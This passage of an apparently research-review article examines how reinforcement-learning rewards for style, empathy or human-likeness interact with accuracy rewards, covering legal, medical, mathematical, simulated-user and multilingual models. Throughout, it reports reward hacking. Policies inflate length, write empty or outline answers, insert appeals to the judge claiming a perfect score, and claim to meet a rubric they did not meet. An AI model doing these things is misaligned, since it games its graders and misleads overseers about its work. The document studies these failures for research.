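The vetoes are better suited to errors than to empty sympathy. A turn that scores +5 for empathy and 0 for everything else earns about +0.08 and triggers no veto, because 0 isn't negative. Such a turn is unattractive because the other seven qualities have 92% of the weight, so a reply that also asks a useful question will score much higher.

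When the researchers removed the vetoes, unsafe responses rose from four to nine in a test set of 500 cases (0.8% to 1.8%), according to the same evaluator that supplied the training reward. The average empathy score fell slightly, from 4.39 to 4.19 out of 5. The vetoes may well have made the model safer, but these results are no evidence that they curbed excessive empathy.

### What changes when a verifier is added

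The results with the legal reward and the process rewards show that a policy will exploit a score for appearance when it has no other way to earn reward, but not that a small style term is harmful when used alongside a good verifier. That depends on how the policy behaves when correctness is also rewarded, and on how much weight correctness gets.

Sahoo and Shenk estimate how much weight a correct answer would need in the legal model's reward. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under their reward, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0. Correctness would therefore have to add more than about 2 points for the short, correct reply to beat a typical long one with no answer. They also suggest simpler changes, such as asking for the answer first or no longer rewarding extra length once a response nears the token limit. Either change could have prevented much of the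 damage without a correctness term.

The mathematical experiments give more direct evidence because researchers have run process rewards both with and without a verifier. Agrawal and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It solved 39.8% with the verifier alone and 14.2% with process scores alone. When they used the verifier wherever it could separate right answers from wrong ones, and process scores only when every answer in the group was wrong, the model solved 39.6%, about the same as with the verifier alone. A 7-billion-parameter model lost little without the verifier, solving 61.0% with process scores alone and 61.7% with the verifier alone.

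This design is close to the opposite of a gated reward, because it uses the less reliable score only when all the answers have failed. That can make sense for a process score, which may distinguish a nearly correct solution from a hopeless one. Agrawal and colleagues also trained the small model only on problems it had previously failed in every attempt. Training with process scores led to 36.4% on MATH-500, compared with 20.0% for the verifier. A style score would be a poor substitute, because it doesn't measure how close a wrong answer came to being correct.

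In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that even a little checking can help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 problems, and in one run gave the verifier the correct answers to only a tenth of them. The best version saved during each run had the following average score over five benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% |
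| Verifier only | 48.3% |
| Process scores only | 49.3% |
| Process scores, plus the verifier on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The good result for process scores alone comes from before step 270. At that step, the run's process reward shot up while its accuracy fell sharply, as the policy began giving irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The run with some verified answers stayed stable.

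A verifier was not enough by itself, though. In these runs, the worst step largely determined the process reward for a solution. When Cheng and colleagues added up the scores of all the steps instead, runs with and without verified answers both collapsed at training step 25. The policy was collecting reward for introductory "thinking" steps without solving the problem.

In another run, with a general-purpose model, the researchers kept the worst-step method and the verified answers but doubled the process reward. Training collapsed at step 365. They attribute this to long, repetitive responses that the verifier accepted as correct, so the verifier had a weakness too. These failures are consistent with the example of the four phone-call answers, where the weight on style determined whether a wrong answer could score higher than a right one.

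Agrawal and colleagues added the verifier's result, weighted between 0 and 1, to each step's process score on every problem. Larger weights brought no consistent improvement and sometimes reduced accuracy. But the process score always kept its full weight, so these results are only weak evidence about adding a small style term to a dominant verifier.

Process scores do not always fail without a verifier. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports completed runs with two mathematics models that showed no sign of reward hacking, which Cheng and colleagues call inevitable in that case. The runs used process scores from a scorer trained without human labels. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, however, hacked both this scorer and a conventionally trained one before training finished.

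All of these mathematical scorers are meant to detect good reasoning, and to some extent they do, so adding them to a verifier can raise accuracy. A score for warmth or casual phrasing is not linked to correctness in this way, so at best a developer can expect it to improve style without reducing accuracy.

Lai and colleagues came closest to testing that. They trained a version of their medical model with the weights on empathy and humility set to zero. Its empathy score was 3.88 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the full model, and its communication score was 39.4, compared with 47.2. Its score for handling emergencies was almost the same, at 54.3 compared with 54.4. They don't report diagnostic accuracy for this version, so rewarding empathy and humility could still have made the full model's diagnoses less accurate.

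## Simulated users rewarded for sounding human

Style was secondary to the answer in the legal and medical projects, but sounding like a real person is part of a simulated user's task. Accuracy also means something different here, either conveying the points in a brief or predicting the content of a particular person's reply.

### Matching a judge or matching the person

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared two ways of training a model to write the next turn of an everyday conversation. They used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short two-person dialogues, and started every run from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

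Two of the runs used GRPO to train the model on scores from an LLM judge, which compared each generated reply with the person's real reply. The other two used no judge and trained the model to assign a higher probability to the real reply. In each pair, one model replied immediately and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

Without reasoning, the probability approach is ordinary SFT. With reasoning, the model writes 16 trains of thought for the same conversation, and training maximises the average of

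log p(y | x, z)

where x is the conversation so far, z is a train of thought and y is the real reply. The model learns to give the real reply a higher probability after each train of thought, as in SFT. It also learns to favour the trains of thought that made the real reply more likely than the group's average. In expectation, this quantity can't exceed log p(y | x), the log-probability of the real reply over all possible reasoning, so training raises a lower bound on it.

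Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were which, and picked the more natural and appropriate reply.

| Training | Win rate against the real reply | Mean log-probability of the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.5% | −3.56 |
| SFT | 47.25% | −1.72 |
| Probability of the real reply, with reasoning | 49.75% | −1.24 |
| Judge's score, without reasoning | No wins | −4.4 |
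| Judge's score, with reasoning | No wins | −10.2 |

Replies as good as the real ones would win about 50% of the time. The gap between SFT and the version with reasoning is about five judgements out of 200, so the human test doesn't show which is better. If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as their size suggests, SFT raised the typical probability of each token in the real reply from about 3% to 18%, while training on the judge's score with reasoning cut it to less than 0.01%.

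Meanwhile the judge's scores kept rising, to about 1.8 out of 2 with reasoning and 1.4 without. The policy wrote long, overly accommodating replies, repeated what the other speaker had just said, asked needless questions, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the policy learned other tricks.

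The judge scored whether a reply had the same meaning as the real one and included all of its information. The researchers considered adding a style score but left it out because even Claude Opus 4.5's style ratings had a correlation of only 0.35 with people's. The style still got worse, because a score for completeness rewards saying more. Leaving out an unreliable style score therefore isn't enough if the model can easily raise the remaining score by changing its style.

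The judge was also weak. It was the same 3-billion-parameter model that the policy started from, and the researchers chose it partly because its scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude's, which correlated above 0.5 with people's. Two correlations of about that size don't guarantee that the small model's scores correlated with people's at all. The tricks worked less well on Claude, which was too expensive to use in training, so the experiment doesn't show how a stronger judge would have done.

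### Why an accurate judge can still be easy to fool

*Echo-N1* also used prompted judges at first, to decide whether a human or a machine had written a passage. The policy's reward rose while its output became stranger. One passage rejects "secular morality" and ends "you, my light, you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with 95% confidence and attributed the broken ending to overflowing emotion.

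The developers then trained two judges of their own, one that saw only the reply and one that also saw the conversation. They tested all the judges on an ordinary set of human and machine text and on a set of outputs that had fooled prompted judges during training.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary text | Accuracy on earlier hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
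| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained, sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained, sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge that saw only the reply did better on these figures, but in reinforcement learning the policy learned to score well with natural-sounding sentences that made little sense in the conversation. The developers found only the other judge usable, although it missed more than two-thirds of the earlier hacks. Its training data included mismatched dialogues, from which it learned to check whether a reply followed from what came before. Testing a judge on old hacks shows whether it would catch those hacks again, but not whether it would catch new ones that a policy may develop when trained against it.

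The same thing happened with the project's reward for empathy. A 72-billion-parameter model that outputs a single score picked the better reply in 98.0% of test pairs, compared with 93.3% for a smaller judge that reasons in words. But a policy trained on the single score soon wrote replies of the maximum length, while one trained with the reasoning judge did not. The developers attribute this to their preference data, in which the better replies were usually longer. Scoring each reply against a fixed reference answer delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000.

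*Echo-N1* also reports a test of conversational memory, common sense, awareness of time and consistency of character. The score fell from 45.5% to 29.1% after SFT on a mixture dominated by role-play, then rose to 34.6% after reinforcement learning on empathy and human tone. The percentages fit a test of 55 questions, so the recovery would be only three questions. The larger change was the drop during SFT, which is when a developer who separates style from accuracy would usually teach style.

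*ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct attack on a judge. The researchers built an 8-billion-parameter model to simulate people in 23 tasks. They first used reinforcement learning to train a specialist for each task. In Sotopia, a set of role-played social encounters, an LLM judge grades several qualities of the dialogue, including the relationship between the characters. The policy began inserting statements meant for the judge, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect.

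An LLM detector found this kind of text in about 20–25% of outputs. Adding a penalty for each detected case reduced the rate to nearly zero. Some of that drop could come from appeals the detector missed, since the policy was now training against the detector too, but a character announcing their own score is fairly easy to detect.

In two other tasks, the judge subtracted points for mistakes, and the policy learned to say less. Suppose a simulated customer gives five details, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and loses one point per mistake. It loses half a point on average, whereas replying "I'm fine" loses nothing. In one of the tasks, replies collapsed into "I'm okay" and "I'm fine". The collapse stopped after the researchers switched to scoring against a rubric and, for that task, also rewarded replies for matching the real reply's length and sharing its words.

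The judge that Gandhi and colleagues used rewarded completeness, which made replies longer, while counting mistakes made them shorter. A policy can easily change length in either direction, so a sudden shift in average length is a useful early warning that the policy has found a shortcut.

### Retraining the discriminator

The simulated user that Gul and colleagues trained talks to an assistant for up to five turns. Its reward for the whole conversation is

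quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

- **Quality** is 1 if the simulator avoids copying its brief, repeating its earlier messages and slipping into the assistant's role. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Coverage** is the share of the user's specific points that the simulator conveys, according to an LLM judge. The simulator sees a vaguer version of the brief than the judge does, so it can't get full marks by paraphrasing.
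- **Naturalness** is 1 if a discriminator gives the messages more than a 50% chance of coming from a real user, and 0 otherwise.
- **Termination** is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after covering every point, −0.2 if it ends too early, and 0 if it never ends it.

Suppose two conversations both pass the quality check. A stiff one that covers every point and ends properly earns 1.2. A natural one that covers half the points and stops early earns 0.5 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.3. Style can therefore make up for missing content under this reward, as in the phone-call example, but coverage still rose during training.

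The discriminator probably explains much of this. Its input includes both the brief and the user's messages. The researchers extracted the briefs from real conversations, so the real users had covered the points, and a conversation that leaves points out looks fake. When the researchers removed both the coverage and termination rewards, coverage still reached 89.8%, so the naturalness reward was partly a reward for accuracy.

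The researchers kept retraining the discriminator on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of this data came from the latest 25 training steps and half from earlier ones, which should make it harder for the policy to return to an earlier way of fooling the discriminator.

A conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, came to an end, covered at least 80% of the points and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors.

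| Training | Coverage | Ended the conversation | Convinced a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.0% | 62.5% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| SFT, then full reward | 88.0% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| No naturalness reward | 90.4% | 56.2% | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| No coverage or termination reward | 89.8% | 30.3% | 81.2% | 19.0% |
| Full reward, frozen discriminator | 88.7% | 73.4% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
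| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 80.2% |

The best simulator that other teams had released produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time.

The run with no naturalness reward provides a comparison that the weather forecasting experiment lacked. Adding the reward lowered coverage by 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance if each figure comes from a single run. It also raised by about 30 percentage points the share of conversations that a detector classified as human, so leaving style out of the reward would have been a poor choice for this task.

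The improvement over SFT is less certain. One of the three detectors was trained specifically to recognise the simulator under test, another was trained on text from all the simulators, and the third was Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Between SFT and the end of reinforcement learning, the simulator's average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 on the first detector and from 50.7 to 36.1 on the second, but rose from 50.7 to 59.2 on Pangram. The overall pass rate rose slightly because passing required only one detector to classify the text as human.

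Reinforcement learning thus made the simulator easier to recognise for a detector trained on its output. Retraining the discriminator still helped a great deal, since the simulator trained against a frozen one scored only 0.8 on the strictest detector. But retraining didn't fully preserve what the model had learned from real users. The simulator also used a median of 59 words to convey each point, slightly more than the 54 it used after SFT, while real users needed 34.

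Zhou and colleagues saw a milder loss. They trained their model first on 21.4 million interactions and then on the specialists' best answers. In the second stage, its average on the 23 tasks rose from 41.1 to 64.6, while its score on a separate measure of how human its text sounded fell from 13.4 to 11.9. That was still well above the 4.2 scored by a standard Qwen chat model of the same size.

### A prompted judge that worked better

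Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had more success with a prompted judge. They first used SFT to train an 8-billion-parameter model on real users' replies. During reinforcement learning, a 397-billion-parameter judge saw a user's earlier messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. It rated which reply the user had written, from 1 for the real one to 7 for the simulated one. The reward was

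(min(score, 5) − 1) / 6

so a score of 5, 6 or 7 earned the same 0.67. The researchers added this cap after early runs in which the policy learned to write replies that the judge considered more human than the real ones. They also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real reply.

They trained a second simulator from the same SFT model, this time rewarding it for matching the content of the real reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had not supplied either reward, rated the first simulator's replies as more human-like. It rated the two simulators about equally on matching the real content, though only the second had been rewarded for that.

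On the original data there wasn't much accuracy to lose. In one test, a simulator trained with the human-likeness reward scored 4.7 out of 100 for content on chat messages and 3.3 on Reddit comments, presumably because people can continue an open-ended conversation in many ways. Customers' messages to a task-oriented assistant are easier to predict, so the result on those is more informative. The content score there was 31.9 with the human-likeness reward, 31.3 with the content reward and 17.9 with SFT alone. Neither of the simulators trained with a reward had trained on those conversations.

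The researchers also recruited 360 people for a Turing test. Each participant read users' earlier messages and chose, from each of ten pairs of replies, the one they thought the user had written. The table shows how often they chose the simulated reply.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49% | 41% |
| SFT, then content reward | 50% | 52% |
| SFT, then human-likeness reward | 57% | 50% |

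On Reddit, the human-likeness reward did better than SFT alone (p = 0.0095) but no better than the content reward. In chat, it did better than both (p = 0.044 and 0.022). These results are modest. A Bonferroni correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125, which only the Reddit improvement over SFT meets.

The 57% result in chat is also odd, because a perfect imitation should win 50% of the time and the SFT model had already reached that level. Participants took the simulated reply for the real one more often than they recognised the real one. The researchers capped the judge's score because a simulator that seems more human than people may be exaggerating the signs that readers look for, and the same concern applies here.

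This judge's success seems to conflict with the poor results Gul and colleagues got from prompted judges, including one that also compared simulated conversations with real ones. Wang and colleagues may have done better partly because they showed the judge each user's history and limited the reward for high scores and unusual lengths. The two teams also measured success differently. A trained detector can pick up statistical patterns that people and prompted judges miss, so a simulator could pass a Turing test with human judges and still be caught by a detector.

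Wang and colleagues also found that their reward worked better than one based on the probability of the real reply, the approach that Gandhi and colleagues favour. This is weak evidence against that approach, because Wang and colleagues left out the part of the training objective that teaches the model the real reply directly and kept only the part that reinforces useful reasoning.

These experiments suggest that a judge's score can be useful when the model has already learned from real replies, the judge is strong and sees a real reply for comparison, and the reward stops rising before the policy starts to exaggerate how people write. None of the studies tested which condition matters most.

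### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

Simulated customers used to test a company's sales assistant need to make realistic decisions as well as sound human. Zhou and colleagues had their model play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks and compared it with people doing the same tasks. On a measure of how customers react to the assistant, the model scored 93.2 and people scored 93.5. But on a measure comparing how often the assistant succeeded with simulated and real customers, the model's error was 0.255, about three times the 0.081 for people. CoSER-8B, an earlier role-playing model, scored only 69.9 on reactions but had an error of 0.109. Realistic reactions from one turn to the next evidently don't guarantee realistic outcomes.

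Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied decisions that cost people money, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of the parents, 793 went on to pay. At 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a conversation, Chen gave a prompted language model the real conversation so far and asked it to write the parent's next message. Another model then labelled the real and simulated messages as resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding.

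After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real messages showed a customer considering the purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the shares were close, at 3.5% and 4.7%. When the agent pushed to close the sale, 18.9% of real customers resisted, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones. In one case, a real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked "How much?" A sales assistant trained against such simulated customers would learn that pitching and pressure work better than they do on real people.

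Chen argues that the error is concentrated among people who didn't buy. In simulation, their rate of resistance was 13.5%, compared with 25.1% in reality, and the share considering a purchase was 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. On a five-stage scale of commitment, the simulator placed non-buyers 0.40 stages too high on average, compared with 0.09 for buyers.

Part of that difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the simulator has no information about who will eventually buy. Suppose, after identical conversations, half the customers say they are busy and never buy, while the other half ask the price and do buy. A perfect simulator would produce the "busy" reply half the time when standing in for either group. Simulated non-buyers would therefore show resistance 50% of the time, compared with 100% for real ones, even though the simulator matched customers overall.

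Chen tried to fix the simulator by telling it that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The simulator then placed non-buyers 0.10 stages too high and buyers 0.19 too low, which Chen interprets as moving the error from one group to the other. But the average error across both groups was only −0.04, and a good simulator that did not know who would buy would show much the same pattern, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen concludes.

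The comparison after sales pitches avoids this problem because it combines buyers and non-buyers, but Chen reports it only for the simulator without the extra instruction. It also relies on customers of a single service and on language-model labels that no person has checked. The simulators were general-purpose models prompted to play a parent, and Chen didn't measure how human they sounded. The study therefore provides no evidence that training for human-likeness makes decisions less realistic, but it gives a reason to measure human-likeness and realistic decision-making separately.

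A developer of simulated customers would also have to reconsider the other rewards. Gul and colleagues' termination reward subtracts 0.2 when a simulated user leaves before covering every point. This penalty makes sense for someone who wants help with a task, but it would train a simulated customer not to hang up on a salesperson. To avoid this, the developer could train on sales calls with known outcomes, including those where the customer left early, and check how often simulated customers refuse, stall or leave after each sales tactic.

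## Learning style first, then training on accuracy alone

In the simplest decoupled design, the developer teaches style through SFT and then runs reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy alone. The policy has no style score to exploit, but nothing in the second stage keeps it from losing the style it learned. When Gul and colleagues trained simulated users without a naturalness reward, the simulated users sounded much less human than they had after SFT.

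Whether a style survives depends largely on how often answers in that style are correct. Even if the style survives, the policy may exploit the accuracy reward, and habits learned during SFT can help it do so.

### When every wording is equally correct

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a reward for correctness creates no preference between equivalent answers. For instance, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, so each gets the same reward.

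The proof concerns a very simple model that replies with a single token. Each prompt has one correct meaning out of two, such as yes or no, and the policy has several equivalent tokens for each meaning. It represents the prompt as a list of numbers, x, and scores each token by multiplying x by that token's weights and adding up the results. Tokens with higher scores have higher probabilities. One step of reinforcement learning changes the weights of token a by

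η × π(a | x) × (R(a) − R̄) × x

where η is the step size and π(a | x) is the token's current probability. R(a) is 1 if the token has the correct meaning and 0 otherwise, and R̄ is the policy's expected reward on this prompt.

Suppose all the tokens that mean "yes" start with identical weights. They have the same probability, and they get the same reward because they mean the same thing. The formula therefore changes their weights by the same amount at every step, so the weights stay identical. SFT breaks this symmetry if the example answers use "yes" more often than "yep".

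The theorem applies only to a policy with no preference among equivalent wordings, so it doesn't show that a style learned through SFT survives. But the same formula indicates what happens to a policy that does have a preference. Suppose the simulated phone customer says "forty-nine bucks" 60% of the time, "$49" 20% of the time and a wrong price 20% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.8. Leaving out the factors that are the same for every answer, the score of the casual answer rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and that of the plain one by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The casual answer was already three times as common as the plain one, and its larger increase raises that ratio.

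In this model, an accuracy reward strengthens whichever correct wording is already most common. This suits a developer who wants one consistent voice, but a simulator that should represent a mix of casual and formal callers gradually loses the rarer way of speaking.

The theorem also assumes that each update accounts for every possible answer, whereas real training samples only a few. If the policy happens to sample "yep" and gets the reward, "yep" becomes more likely than the equally correct "yes". Liang and colleagues show that these changes average out to zero while the two wordings are equally likely, but a single change is enough to make one more likely than the other. The formula then favours the more likely wording, so a chance difference can grow. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces this noise without eliminating it.

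They focused on the other half of the design and found that SFT on style can reduce accuracy even when every example is correct. In their model, the policy outputs its most likely token. If it gives "yes" a probability of 40%, and "no" and "nope" 30% each, it answers "yes" even though the negative answer has a total probability of 60%. This error can arise when the examples always express one meaning the same way but vary the wording of the other.

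In one simulation, the example answers used a single wording 99% of the time for one meaning and split evenly between two wordings for the other. Errors rose from zero to about 13% on an earlier task and 19% on the new one, then fell below 2% with much longer training. Real language models are far more complicated, but the result is a good reason to measure accuracy both after the style stage and at the end.

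### When one style is right more often

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, reached a different conclusion about style. They studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers when the prompt gives the model a persona, such as a mathematics expert or a kindergartener. In their simplified account, the policy first picks a style and then reasons in that style. If training finds the best balance between accuracy and the KL penalty, each style s ends up with a probability proportional to

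π_ref(s) × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ(s)]

where π_ref(s) is the style's probability before reinforcement learning, μ(s) is the share of answers in that style that are correct, and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The reward never measures style, but a style that leads to more correct answers still becomes more common.

Suppose SFT has taught the phone customer to speak casually 70% of the time and formally 30%. The right price appears in 80% of its formal answers but only 40% of its casual ones, perhaps because casual speakers round $49 to "about fifty". With β = 0.5, e^(1/β) is about 7.39. The bracket is 1 + 6.39 × 0.4 = 3.56 for the casual style and 1 + 6.39 × 0.8 = 6.11 for the formal one. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 2.49 and 1.83, so the casual share falls from 70% to 2.49 / (2.49 + 1.83), or 58%.

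The table shows the result for other success rates, keeping the formal style's at 80%.

| Casual answers that are right | Casual share after training, β = 0.5 | Casual share after training, β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 10% | 38% | 23% |
| 0% | 28% | 0% |

Under the formula, a policy trained with β close to 0 ends up with the mix of styles found among its correct answers before reinforcement learning. In the example, 28% of all answers were casual and correct, and 24% were formal and correct, so the casual share becomes 28/52, or 54%. The β of 0.02 that Sahoo and Shenk used for their legal model is small enough for this to hold almost exactly.

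Before starting reinforcement learning, a developer can sample answers from the SFT model and compare the style of the correct ones with the rest, which takes little compute. If the correct answers are noticeably stiffer, accuracy training will probably make the model stiffer. Real runs usually stop before they reach the optimum, so the test predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

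The two theoretical results are compatible. In Liang and colleagues' model, wording can't affect whether an answer is correct. Oh and colleagues allow style to affect the reasoning, and therefore the chance of a correct answer. If all styles are equally accurate, the bracketed term in their equation is the same for each, and the mix of styles stays at 70/30.

Even then, nothing in their formula corresponds to the growing lead in the "forty-nine bucks" example. The formula describes the end point of training with a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward its original mix, but the example's update has no such penalty.

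### Playing a character after mathematics training

The persona experiments show that style can greatly affect accuracy. Oh and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on MATH-500 with 16 personas. It solved 46.0% of the problems with the best persona and 28.6% with the worst.

They then trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their remedy for lost style, PerMix-RLVR, uses the same reward but adds a randomly chosen persona to each training prompt. They also tried SFT on solutions that GPT-5-mini had rewritten in the persona's voice. None of the training personas appeared in the tests.

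They measured role-playing with PersonaGym, in which LLM judges rate how well a model plays an assigned character. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 16 personas, along with two PersonaGym ratings. Persona consistency measures whether the model keeps its assigned identity when questioned, and linguistic habits measures whether it talks like the character.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500, worst persona | Persona consistency | Linguistic habits |
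|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 83.5% | 42.5% | 28.6% | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Accuracy reward | 86.1% | 46.8% | 34.0% | 3.06 | 2.13 |
| Accuracy reward, personas in the prompts | 86.4% | 47.1% | 41.0% | 3.41 | 2.44 |
| SFT on solutions in the persona's voice | 78.7% | 37.4% | 24.8% | 3.31 | 2.25 |

Accuracy training lowered both role-playing ratings, consistency and linguistic habits, and adding personas to the prompts prevented this without reducing accuracy. But the differences are small. All the PersonaGym scores are multiples of 1/32, which is consistent with two judges giving whole-number ratings for each of 16 personas. If so, consistency fell by a total of 4 points across 32 ratings, and linguistic habits by 10. The drop in linguistic habits is more convincing, and that rating is also closer to style. The average over all five PersonaGym ratings rose slightly, from 2.76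 to 2.79.

The formula explains part of the remedy's success. Without personas in training, the policy learns which of its usual styles work, and a persona at test time requires a style it hasn't practised. With personas, it learns to solve problems in many voices, which fits the large improvement for the worst persona. But the formula doesn't explain why consistency rose above the starting model's, since the policy wasn't rewarded for staying in character. That increase is about 7 rating points, so it could be chance.

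The first stage may itself reduce accuracy. In SFT, learning to solve problems in a character's voice lowered scores by almost 5 percentage points on GSM8K and about 5 on MATH-500. Oh and colleagues didn't follow this SFT with reinforcement learning, so they didn't test the full two-stage design. Their accuracy-only run shows what happens to a general ability to play characters, which may be easier or harder to lose than a single style learned through SFT.

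Still, the remedy would be easy to add to a two-stage design. The developer of a simulated customer could describe a different caller in each training prompt, including how that caller talks, and keep rewarding only factual accuracy.

### A model that switched to English

The clearest example of a model losing something it learned in SFT involves which language it answers in. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Gnani.AI for English and eight Indian languages. After SFT, the model answered in the correct script between 93.5% and 99.1% of the time in one multilingual test.

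The developers then ran GRPO on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, output in a fixed data format, and office tasks that require calling software tools. The reward depended only on task success, not on the language of the answer. Accuracy on 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8%. But on a set of reading questions in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, and the score for matching the expected answer fell from 36.5 to 17.2.

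Most of this loss seems to come from the choice of language. Accuracy roughly doubled among the answers that were still in the right script, but those answers are a small and unrepresentative group, so some loss of reading ability is still possible.

English answers earned 0.168 more reward on average during training, and the gap came almost entirely from the data-format and office tasks. We would expect this from Oh and colleagues' formula, because English was correlated with success even though the reward ignored language. The figure is only suggestive, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, while an average over all answers may partly reflect which prompts were easier.

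The mathematics result shows that an accuracy reward can also teach a style. The verifier looked for the final answer in a box, a standard way of marking it. Accuracy among boxed answers barely changed during training, and Raj and colleagues calculate that the model's increased use of boxes accounts for 94% of the improvement. The policy learned the convention its verifier depended on and dropped another that no reward covered. They warn that a convention learned in SFT can disappear quickly this way, even as benchmark scores improve.

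They also trained a second version from the same SFT model, adding a reward for using the right language, a penalty for repetition and an extra task in Indian languages. Its score on the reading questions rose from 36.5 after SFT to 50.4. Because they changed several things together, we can't tell how much the language reward contributed. But the result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model worse at using the right language. As in the low-resource reasoning experiment, though, a program can check which language a model uses, unlike a casual or warm tone.

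### Restoring a style afterwards

Another option is to let the style change during training and correct it at the end. Raj and colleagues tried this after training their second version against an LLM judge of helpfulness. The model was better at coding and general knowledge, but when a question called for a few words copied from a passage, it put them in a full sentence. Its scores on such questions fell by 24 to 38 points, although its answers contained the right words about as often as before.

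They repaired the damage with on-policy distillation. The judge-trained model wrote responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities at every position toward those of a teacher, the version of the model from before the judge training. This recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks where scores had fallen. The prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the model started giving short answers again without practising on the kind of question where it had stopped giving them.

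The model kept about three-quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but the repair also lowered scores in areas that hadn't needed fixing, by 2.6 points on a test of following instructions and by 4.8 on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages. Averaging the weights of the two versions took less compute but recovered only 41% of the loss on the short-answer questions, compared with 84% for distillation.

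A developer could use the same method after accuracy training, with the SFT model as the teacher. But this teacher is less accurate than its student, so training the student to match its probabilities could bring back some of the teacher's mistakes along with its style. Choosing prompts that call for conversation rather than exact facts might reduce the number of mistakes that return.

A short SFT stage after GRPO is simpler still, because it needs only example texts in the right style. The developer should check that the facts in those texts are correct and measure accuracy again afterwards. Even a modest amount of SFT for style can reduce accuracy substantially, as it did when training on the persona-voiced solutions lowered the GSM8K score by 5 points. A few hundred updates may be enough to restore a tone the model has used before, but if the style returns only when accuracy falls, the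 developer has only moved the trade-off to a later stage.

### How the first stage can help a model cheat

A policy that gets no reward for style may still exploit the grader that scores its accuracy. A program that checks a price is hard to exploit, but many factual tasks need an LLM judge. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with a judge that compared each answer to a rubric, a list of points a good answer should contain.

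Before reinforcement learning, they prepared the model in one of two ways. In the SFT version, a larger model saw the rubric and wrote answers designed to score well, and the smaller model learned to reproduce them. In the on-policy distillation version, the smaller model wrote its own answers, and the larger model, which again saw the rubric, supplied token probabilities.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers used keywords and phrases to find answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. They had the same judge regrade those answers, telling it to give no credit for such claims and to quote the text that supported each point.

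| First stage | Answers with such claims | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One question required deriving a formula in statistical physics. The model that started from SFT wrote that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks. The model that started from distillation wrote out actual equations and received 0.648.

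Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers contained some such claims alongside real content. SFT would have taught the smaller model to make them, and reinforcement learning would have made them more common because the judge gave them credit. By the end, all eight answers to a prompt got full rubric marks 41.2% of the time, so the rubric score no longer separated a real derivation from a claim to have written one.

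Better instructions for the larger model didn't solve the problem. In another run, the researchers asked it to write a complete answer and no longer told it to maximise the score. The smaller model then learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it listed things to discuss, such as "Provide a quantitative example", and got full marks without explaining them. By step 896, a search for such lists flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

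These results don't show that SFT is a bad way to begin, because the researchers don't report how often a model made such claims after reinforcement learning alone. In final scores, SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone in six of seven comparisons, and starting with distillation did better still in all seven. Those scores came from a different judge, which the researchers had warned about these tricks.

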